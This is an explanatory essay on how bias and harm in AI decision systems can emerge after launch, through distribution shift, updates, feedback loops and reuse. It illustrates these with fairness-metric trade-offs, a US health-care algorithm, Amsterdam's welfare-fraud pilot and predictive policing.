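# Preventing unintended bias and harm when AI systems are launched, learn, change and are reused

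## What can go wrong after an AI system is launched

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or inform decisions about people. Banks use predictive systems to select loan applications, hospitals to flag patients who may be ill, and employers to sort job applicants. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, answer questions on almost anything. Before launch, a careful developer checks whether such a system works worse for some groups than for others. That check covers one version of the system, on one dataset, at one moment. Deployment, the period when the system is in real use, may last for years. In that time, the people it serves may change, its developer may update it, it may learn from its own results, and someone may use it for a purpose that nobody tested.

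CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warns that an algorithm can satisfy a fairness criterion and still cause harm once people work with it. It advises teams to watch for new groups of users whom the system may treat differently. The ICO (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, says fairness measures alone cannot show that a system is fair, partly because the environment around it keeps changing.

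### What a fairness test measures

For a hospital system that flags patients who may have a certain disease, the true-positive rate is the share of patients with the disease that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease that it flags. Testers compute both rates separately for each group. The difference between two groups in any such rate, in percentage points, is called a disparity or subgroup gap. A system with no gap in either rate satisfies equalised odds. Statistical parity instead requires that two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, regardless of their members' true outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that parity is practical because testers can check it without knowing true outcomes, which are often missing.

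Their example of an invented bank shows how these measures can give different results. The bank preselects mortgage applicants whom it expects to repay. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 (33%) would repay, as would 200 of 2,000 young workers (10%). The share who would repay is the group's base rate. The bank can choose among three classifiers.

| Classifier | Group | Preselected | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
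|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Experienced | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A | Young | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | Experienced | 43% | 70% | 30% |
| B | Young | 34% | 70% | 30% |
| C | Experienced | 30% | 70% | 10% |
| C | Young | 30% | 70% | 26% |

Classifier A treats the groups identically on every measure and is worthless, since it picks out good and bad risks equally often, as a lottery would. Classifier B is useful and makes errors at equal rates, but it preselects more of the experienced workers. Classifier C restores parity, and now young applicants who will not repay get through far more often than experienced ones. The algebra behind this is short. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the true-positive rate, plus the remainder times the false-positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection is therefore

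(difference in base rates) × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

That product is zero only when the base rates are equal or when the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of applicant apart.

A similar conflict set off much of the public debate about fair algorithms. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that US officials use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. On another measure it treated them alike: a Black and a white defendant with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings can be true at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why with an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017. Write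 *p* for a group's base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who turn out to be real cases. Then

false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true-positive rate.

If a flag is equally likely to be correct in two groups (equal positive predictive value, or PPV) but their base rates differ, the groups can't have both equal false-positive rates and equal true-positive rates unless the classifier is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) surveys these results and notes that parity, equal error rates and calibration (scores that mean the same in every group) conflict with one another in this way when base rates differ.

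Philosophers disagree about which measure to give up, and mathematics does not settle the question. Brian Hedden holds that calibration is the only statistical condition that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. Others judge an error by its effect on the person. A false positive that puts someone in jail is a grave wrong, but one that leads to an offer of help may not be a wrong at all. On this view, the right measure depends on the decision being made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads.

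Any gap in an AI system's performance between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that when groups differ in health or circumstances, even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally across them. They add that fairness depends on what a decision policy does to people in the place where it operates. If so, no laboratory result can establish in advance whether a system is fair.

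### Distribution shift

Test results apply to real use only to the extent that the test resembles it. Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it processes in use. Which fairness measure fails, and whether anyone notices, depends on what has shifted.

Sometimes the people a system encounters after launch differ from those in its training data. The ICO gives the example of a speech recognition system trained on speakers from one area and then used by people with other accents. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

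In other cases the outcome becomes more or less common. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) imagine a hospital that trained a disease model on data from 2019 and made its error rates equal across groups. By 2023 the disease has spread in one group but not in another. They prove that if sick patients in each group still look like that group's sick patients did in 2019, and the same is true of healthy patients, the true- and false-positive rates stay the same, so an organisation that promised equal error rates still meets that promise without changing the model.

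Statistical parity has no such protection. If the repayment rate of the bank's young workers rose from 10% to 33%, classifier B would preselect 43% of them instead of 34%. A positive prediction would also be a stronger sign of repayment, since 54% of the preselected young workers would repay, up from 21%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot satisfy parity both before and after a change in base rates, unless the groups' base rates move in one exact proportion. The measure chosen before launch therefore partly determines which later events count as failures.

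The hardest change to handle is a change in how features relate to outcomes, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls conditional shift and the ICO calls concept drift. After a recession, for instance, a spell of unemployment is weaker evidence about a worker than it was before, so an old hiring model will misjudge people whose applications look exactly like earlier ones. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the damage from different kinds of shift in systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough to meet a target for precision (the share of their answers that are right). When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix brought precision back to about 94%, though the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. Reweighting did not help under conditional shift, because the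 inputs looked the same as before. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the shift was mild, but when it was twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

### Emergent bias

Researchers had a name for harm that appears after launch well before machine learning became common. *Bias in Computer Systems*, by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum (1996), classified bias by its source. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, a workshop report by Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), summarises the scheme and calls a system biased only if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. This definition excludes random mistakes, as well as systematic errors that produce no unfair outcome.

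Preexisting bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and design the system. Research in the 1980s, for example, found designers who unknowingly wrote software that suited boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from design decisions and the limits of the tools, such as the need to turn a human quality into a number. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, typically some time after the design is complete, because knowledge, the users or their values have changed. The report's example is educational software that rewards competition, which disadvantages pupils whose culture prizes cooperation. The report argues that designers can almost always find preexisting and technical bias while they build a system, but that they need users to find emergent bias.

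The boundaries between these types of bias are not sharp. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, calls the division a good starting point but too coarse for present debates. For example, the workshop report opens with a computerised voting card that led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. The report classes this as technical bias, but a mismatch between the skills designers assumed and the skills users have is also a standard example of emergent bias. Later papers use the term "emergent bias" differently. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) treats it as arising from feedback between a system and its surroundings, while *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) uses it for bias that arises when several AI systems interact. The 1996 definition is the broadest,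 and it includes the case people find most surprising, in which bias emerges although the system itself has not changed.

### A gap from a model that never changes

Suppose a hospital's system looks for a disease in two groups of patients, A and B. It finds 74% of the real cases in group A. In group B the disease takes two forms. The system finds 80% of the cases of the first form and 50% of the cases of the second. At the time of the test, 80% of group B's real cases have the first form and 20% the second, so the group's true-positive rate is

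0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 50% = 74%.

The groups are level and the system passes. Some years later the two forms have become equally common among group B's cases:

0.50 × 80% + 0.50 × 50% = 65%.

The system still detects 74% of cases in group A, but that is now 9 points more than in group B. Of every 1,000 people in group B who have the disease, it misses 350 instead of 260. This happened even though nobody changed the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) and the system recognises each form of the disease as well as it did on the first day. Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee does not apply here because it requires the real cases within a group to keep looking the same, and they have not.

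The hospital could easily overlook this. If group B supplies a fifth of all real cases, the overall true-positive rate falls only from 74% to about 72%. But anyone who split group B's cases by form before launch could have seen the weakness, because the group average hid a 30-point gap in the true-positive rate between the two forms. With that figure, the hospital could have calculated the effect of any future mix. For every 10 percentage points of group B's cases that shift from the first form to the second, the group's true-positive rate falls by 3 points.

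A reliable figure requires enough data, however. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors tend to compute one number per group and compare it with a fixed threshold, which produces both false alarms and missed disparities in small groups. If the test set held 100 real cases from group B, only 20 of them would have the second form. A system that found 10 of those 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

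A shifting patient mix is one way for harm to arrive late, and there are four main routes by which it can do so:

- Rollout brings a system its first real users, who may differ from the people in the test data.
- Learning from its own results can entrench an early skew, as when an algorithm keeps showing engineering jobs to men because men clicked on them before.
- Change by the maker, through retraining or a new version, can raise average performance while it moves errors from one group to another.
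- Redeployment puts an existing system to use on different people, in a different place or for a different purpose, where even an accurate model can become biased, as *The Gold in Bias* (2026) notes.

### Is there a duty to anticipate?

The case for a duty to look for such harm in advance depends on who controls the system and who profits from it, as well as on the possibility of harm. Those who make and run the system can test it on subgroups, limit its use or withdraw it, but the patient or applicant can do none of this. The makers and operators also profit from it, and it is hard to defend letting them take the gains while strangers bear the harm from undetected errors.

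Perhaps most important, they can see patterns of harm that the people affected cannot. A patient whose disease the system missed knows about one missed diagnosis at most. The 9-point gap appears only across many patients' records, which the hospital holds. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) bases a strong duty on this difference in the case of AI assistants, where harm may build up too gradually for the user to notice while the developer is well placed to detect it. The paper concludes that such a developer has an obligation to know, and that remaining ignorant is already a breach. Part of that argument rests on the reliance that developers encourage in their users, and a loan applicant who never chose the bank's software has not relied on it in the same way. But the point about who can see the pattern also applies to the applicant.

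*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) bases a similar duty on the obligations that come with people's roles. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm in the operation. Whoever deploys an AI system takes on a similar role and must guard against the harms that its deployment imposes on others. Blame after the event depends on this earlier duty, which also determines how far the blame extends.

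Critics can reply that nobody can have a duty to foresee the unforeseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which are systems that act with some independence. Neither the developer nor the user who instructed the agent can predict what it will do, and the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that audits tend to examine components one at a time, but discrimination can arise from how they interact, so a system can do harm even when every component passes its audit.

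This objection confuses predicting an event with anticipating a kind of event. No one at the hospital could have predicted the year in which the second form of the disease would spread, but anyone could have known that the mix of patients might change, and a breakdown by form of the disease would have shown which patients would then be worse off. In 1996, Friedman and colleagues conceded that complete freedom from bias may be impossible to guarantee, and asked instead for a reasonable degree of it, as a standard for judging negligence. That standard seems right, since drivers and surgeons already have a legal duty to take reasonable care, even though they cannot predict their accidents either.

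The objection still has some force when a change does not show up in the inputs, or when harm comes from an interaction that nobody has seen before. Such harm cannot be predicted, but there is still a duty to keep collecting data on outcomes and to act on it.

Others object that too many people contribute to an AI system for any one of them to be responsible. One firm may train a model, another adapt it, a third sell the product, and a hospital set the threshold. This is called the problem of many hands, a name that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces to Dennis Thompson's work on public officials. The problem is real. When people cannot tell whom to blame, they may blame the machine and overlook the humans behind it, as *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes.

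But having many contributors should not do much to excuse a company, because their number is partly a matter of choice. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that such barriers to accountability are not inherent in software and result from how firms produce it and institutions adopt it. Work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, cited in *Governing AI Agents*, suggests that companies may even bring many contributors into AI supply chains strategically.

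Duties that come with a role also don't shrink when there are more roles. Two drivers on the same road must each guard against a collision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts that its approach leaves many parties responsible where others saw a gap in responsibility, and regards this as the easier problem to solve. The work then has to be divided among those parties, and lawmakers have begun to divide it. In the hospital example, the division is fairly clear. The maker can measure how well the system detects each form of the disease, and the hospital can count how many of its patients have each form. Neither can work out that group B's rate has fallen to 65% unless the maker shares its detection rates or the hospital shares its counts.

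## Testing and limiting a system's first release

Developers usually test a system on records of past cases whose outcomes they already know. In the hospital example, splitting those records by form of the disease would have exposed the weakness in group B. Other faults stay hidden however finely the tester splits the records. The system may predict the wrong thing, the records may leave some people out, or staff may use the system's advice in ways the developer did not expect.

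### What stored data cannot show

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers there run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had unusually full access to its inputs, its target and its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' health. The hospital automatically put patients with the top 3% of scores forward for extra help, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

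At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. But equally ill patients did not receive equal care. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic entries from 17.7% to 46.5%.

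An ordinary test of predicted costs against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The remedy was to change what the model predicted. When the researchers trained new models in the same way to predict several different outcomes, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% for the model predicting total cost to 26.7% for the one predicting chronic conditions.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Changing the algorithm's prediction target to combine health with cost cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the product, to show that it did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied, correctly, that the model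 was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". But hospitals were using the predictions to find people who needed care.

Chicago Booth's *Holding algorithmic bias at bay* describes how the school's Center for Applied AI, which has worked with health systems since November 2019, has often traced faulty algorithms to the same mistake, a poor choice of target. The centre's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises teams to start by defining what an ideal algorithm would predict, which they can then compare with what the real one predicts. That comparison need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method that identified the least biased target in a similar cost dataset from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. Fierce Healthcare's *Patients gain protections against discrimination* reported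 that in 2024 the US government began to require hospitals and insurers to assess patient-care algorithms for discrimination.

Testers also cannot measure errors on people who are missing from the records. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a hiring service at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Five years of records contained about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy but nobody aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The audit found this gap by comparing the records with official labour statistics, since no comparison within the records could have revealed it.

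The effect of staff is also unknown, because a test on stored data evaluates the system's advice but not the decisions staff then make. Barcelona's analysts chose search terms and final names without written criteria or any record of their reasons, so nobody can now tell how much of any gap came from them and how much from the platform. In the US hospital, doctors could correct the algorithm but left most of the bias in place. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain, while picking those with the worst predicted health among them would have given 26.9%.

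### A release in four steps

A cautious organisation looks for such faults while they can harm few people. It starts with an impact assessment before the system is built. The team writes down which decision the system will inform, how its target differs from the ideal one, who each kind of error would harm and how well the present process works. It also compares the people in the data with the people the system will serve. The assessment needs input from people in every group that the system could harm, including groups missing from the records, but they need not be a statistical sample. The project should stop at this stage if nobody can measure what matters, if the likely benefit is too small to justify the intrusion, or if those affected raise an objection that the organisation cannot answer. The team should also set the largest acceptable gap between groups before it has results, because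 afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that the results meet.

The next step is silent running, in which the system scores real, current cases while staff decide as before, without seeing the scores. The team measures error rates for each group and compares them with the results on stored data. To learn whom the system misses, the team has to establish the truth about a random sample of people the system did not flag, as well as those it did.

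The sample can be large. Suppose the hospital wants to detect the gap between true-positive rates of 74% in group A and 65% in group B, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real gap. If group B supplies a fifth of all real cases, the hospital needs about 270 cases from group B and 1,070 from group A. If one patient in 20 has the disease, the system needs to score nearly 27,000 patients to find that many cases. The release should stop if a gap exceeds the limit, if errors are much more common than in the earlier test, or if the team cannot collect enough cases to tell.

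Medicine has used silent running most, though without agreed rules. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025, which varied widely in the terms they used and their reasons for running the trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the measures used varied just as much. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see a major gap in evidence on how well, fairly and safely medical AI performs in the places that use it.

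In a limited pilot, staff see the system's advice and act on it for a small number of real people, so the team can measure final decisions, the burden on people whom the system wrongly selects, and how often staff overrule the system for each group. The team should leave a random share of cases under the old process for comparison. If about 10% of each group is wrongly selected, the team needs about 770 people per group to estimate the gap between two groups to within 3 percentage points, and about 1,730 per group to estimate it to within 2. The pilot should end if the gap exceeds the limit, if the margin of error is too wide to rule that out, or if the system does no better than the process it would replace.

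The organisation then expands use in stages, perhaps from a tenth of cases to a third to all of them, and repeats the same measurements after each increase. Larger numbers let the team examine groups that were too small to assess in the pilot, so each stage should last until it has enough cases from the next smallest group. If a gap exceeds the limit, the organisation returns to the previous stage. Each new site needs its own silent run, because systems can fail when moved to a new setting. Once expansion is complete, statistical alarms replace the checks at each stage.

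### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed most of these steps with Smart Check, a model meant to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city had reason to be careful because the national government had earlier wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile risk, a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Welfare investigators can also demand bank records and visit people's homes, and according to the city's figures, more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

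Journalists obtained several versions of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, and the city ran tests for them on its confidential data. The journalists published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 features, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the real population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

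From late 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. It objected to using age as a risk factor and said that processing so much personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The project continued. Developers did remove the variables that might discriminate, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

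The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports worked out four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
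| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged people, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. On that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

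To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case counted. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others among cases that deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that did not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap between nationality groups almost disappeared. But other gaps grew, including the one between parents and non-parents. Parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made the difference larger. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register nevertheless stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

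The live pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first result. The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city could not compare the model and caseworkers side by side because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised, but found no clear explanation for the reversed bias.

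The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam differs from the journalists'. According to the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The city gives no figures there, while the journalists used error counts that the city had supplied, so their account of the model's performance is better supported. The city's description of the bias analysis as inconclusive is easier to defend. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 points is within a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin about 4.

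Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing, but because of this doubt Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### Whether the city should have tried

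Amsterdam's experience can count as a success for testing, because the silent run found one bias, the pilot found another, and the city withdrew the model before it reached most applicants. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, argues that progress requires trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that ending the project meant going back to caseworkers whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected.

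Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks it used every recommended tool on "fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that balancing the data by nationality could leave groups such as migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. He would prefer that the city use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) goes further and calls for a ban on such profiling in social security, even where humans make the final decision. One of its reasons is that fraud is hard to observe, so developers use honest mistakes as a substitute, a problem similar to the hospital algorithm's.

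The critics have the better argument on whether the project should have begun. Two months before the city found the first bias, the Participation Council objected mainly that the intrusion was out of proportion to the problem, and no pilot result could have answered that objection. The city let the council influence which variables went into the model but not whether to build it, so the city's impact assessment could improve the project but not stop it. Berkers's point is still a valid criticism of what came next, because the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times.

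### The limits of a pilot

An organisation can learn little about small groups from even a well-run pilot. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found that non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the rate for men, but five years of records contained only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. At that rate, a three-month pilot would have yielded about 14. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as the migrant women in de Zwart's warning, have even fewer cases. The team can extend the pilot for these groups, pool results with other organisations or review each case by hand, but it shouldn't treat the absence of a measurable gap as evidence that no gap exists.

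A short pilot also covers only one period. The gap between men and women in Barcelona's shortlisting was 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022, so a pilot in either year would have given a poor estimate for the other. Some outcomes also take longer to appear than any pilot lasts, so a bank that tests a lending model for three months will not learn who repays a five-year loan.

Staff may also behave unusually well during a trial. Amsterdam wrote instructions and trained its employees not to trust the model too much, and everyone involved knew the city was watching the results. People with a heavier workload and no evaluation team nearby may accept more of the system's advice, or ignore it more often for some groups than for others. After some months of normal use, the organisation can check for this by counting again how often staff overrule the system for each group.

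## How systems that learn in use reinforce their own errors

Once a system is in full use, its outputs start to shape the data it later learns from or acts on. This is called a feedback loop. For example, a bank that retrains its lending model every year has repayment records only for the loans that earlier versions approved. The next model is trained on those records, so it tends to repeat the earlier decisions. EU law requires the makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) counts these loops among the sources of distribution shift. The system itself causes the shift here, unlike in the hospital example, where the patients changed for other reasons.

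### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to that applicant. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because the label (the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict) exists only for people who received a particular decision. Similarly, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that a criminal court can observe whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge released that defendant beforehand.

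The group whose outcomes are unknown can be much larger than the group whose outcomes are known. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of LendingClub, a US online lender. They cover 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and 337,277 rejected applications. The rejected applications make up 86% of the total, and the records can't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict repayment and lends to a group of applicants only if it expects at least 80% of them to repay. In each of two groups, 85% would repay. The bank has records of 20 past loans to each group. In the first, 17 borrowers repaid (85%), but in the second only 15 did (75%). A sample of 20 from a group with an 85% repayment rate will fall below 80% by chance about one time in six. The bank lends to the first group and refuses the second. A year later it has hundreds of new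 records for the first group but the same 20 for the second, so the retrained model's estimate for the second group is still below 80% and the bank refuses it again.

If the bank instead overestimated how likely a group was to repay, it would lend, see the defaults and lower its estimate. When it is too pessimistic, it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. This harms groups with few past loans most, because the chance of such bad luck falls to about 2% with 200 past loans instead of 20. Checking the bank's recent loans would not reveal the error, because the model predicts repayment well for the people who got loans.

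### Patrols that follow their own records

The best-studied loop of this kind is in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one such product, PredPol, with data from Oakland, California. According to a column published by the American Mathematical Society, when they added the arrests made in targeted areas to the data, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

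In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) use a simple model to explain why predictive policing systems can reinforce their own errors. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn, but crimes in the other district that day add no balls.

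Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to patrol A more. The officer goes to A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of new records come from A. After one more recorded crime, A's expected share is

(60 + 0.6) / 101 = 60%.

The same holds after every later crime, so the expected split stays at 60/40 and the records never show that the districts have equal crime rates. In any single run, early luck moves A's share up or down before it settles. In about 95% of runs that start with 100 balls, it settles between 50% and 70%. For runs that start with six red balls and four black ones, the range is roughly 30% to 86%. An officer who chose a district by tossing a fair coin would have found that the rates were equal.

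Unequal rates make things worse. Let a patrol find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, and keep the 60/40 start. B's share of the next recorded crime is

(0.40 × 11%) / (0.40 × 11% + 0.60 × 10%) = 42%,

which is more than its 40% share of the urn. B's share therefore tends to creep upwards, and the same thing happens at every other starting point. Ensign and colleagues prove that the process ends with every patrol in B, although B has only slightly more crime.

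That end can be very far away, since with rates this close B would typically need more than 100 trillion recorded crimes to reach a 90% share of the urn. The drift is much faster when the rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, because each new record then makes up more of the data. The researchers' simulation had both features. It used the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, where estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending all of them there. Adding crimes that residents report, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

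Their correction discounts crimes found where police were already likely to be. When the officer finds a crime in A, the record goes into the urn only with a probability equal to B's current share, and the reverse for B. Write *x* for A's share of the urn. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then

- for A: *x* × (A's crime rate) × (1 − *x*)
- for B: (1 − *x*) × (B's crime rate) × *x*.

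The two shares cancel, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. With equal crime rates and a 60/40 split, the factor is 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) for both districts, so the urn moves towards 50/50. The method treats the software as a black box and filters only its inputs. In simulated PredPol runs with this filter, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of varying wildly, though they remained noisy.

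The correction depends on strong assumptions. Officers must choose districts at random with known probabilities, every district must keep some chance of a visit, and a patrol must find crime at the true local rate. Residents must also report crime equally readily everywhere. Ensign and colleagues concede that real reporting is noisy and varies by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might then fail. If officers search people more aggressively in A, for example, the corrected urn will settle on a ratio that reflects the searches, because the filter corrects only for where police went.

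### When retraining settles down

In the urn model, patrols changed only which crimes the police recorded, but predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and study what happens when an organisation keeps retraining its model on the results.

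A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues can be recast as lending. At a standard interest rate, 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay. Borrowers with better predictions get cheaper loans, and every 10 points that a prediction is above 50% raises repayment 2 points above its standard-rate level. Predictions below 50% lower it in the same way. The first model predicts 70% and 30%, and the resulting interest rates shift repayment to 74% and 26%. A retrained model predicts those figures, which shifts repayment to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the process settles at 75% and 25%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, meaning that the model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.

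Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities. The first, ε, measures how far the data move when the model changes. The second, γ, measures how sharply the training loss (the error score that training minimises) curves upwards around its lowest point. The third, β, limits how quickly the slope of that loss can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

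ε < γ / β.

In other words, people must respond weakly enough to the model that each round of training undoes more disturbance than it creates. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar would happen if a traffic app showed a road as clear, sent every driver there, and then showed it as jammed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the conditions fails. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that training on several past snapshots of the data, instead of only the latest, achieves convergence in more cases.

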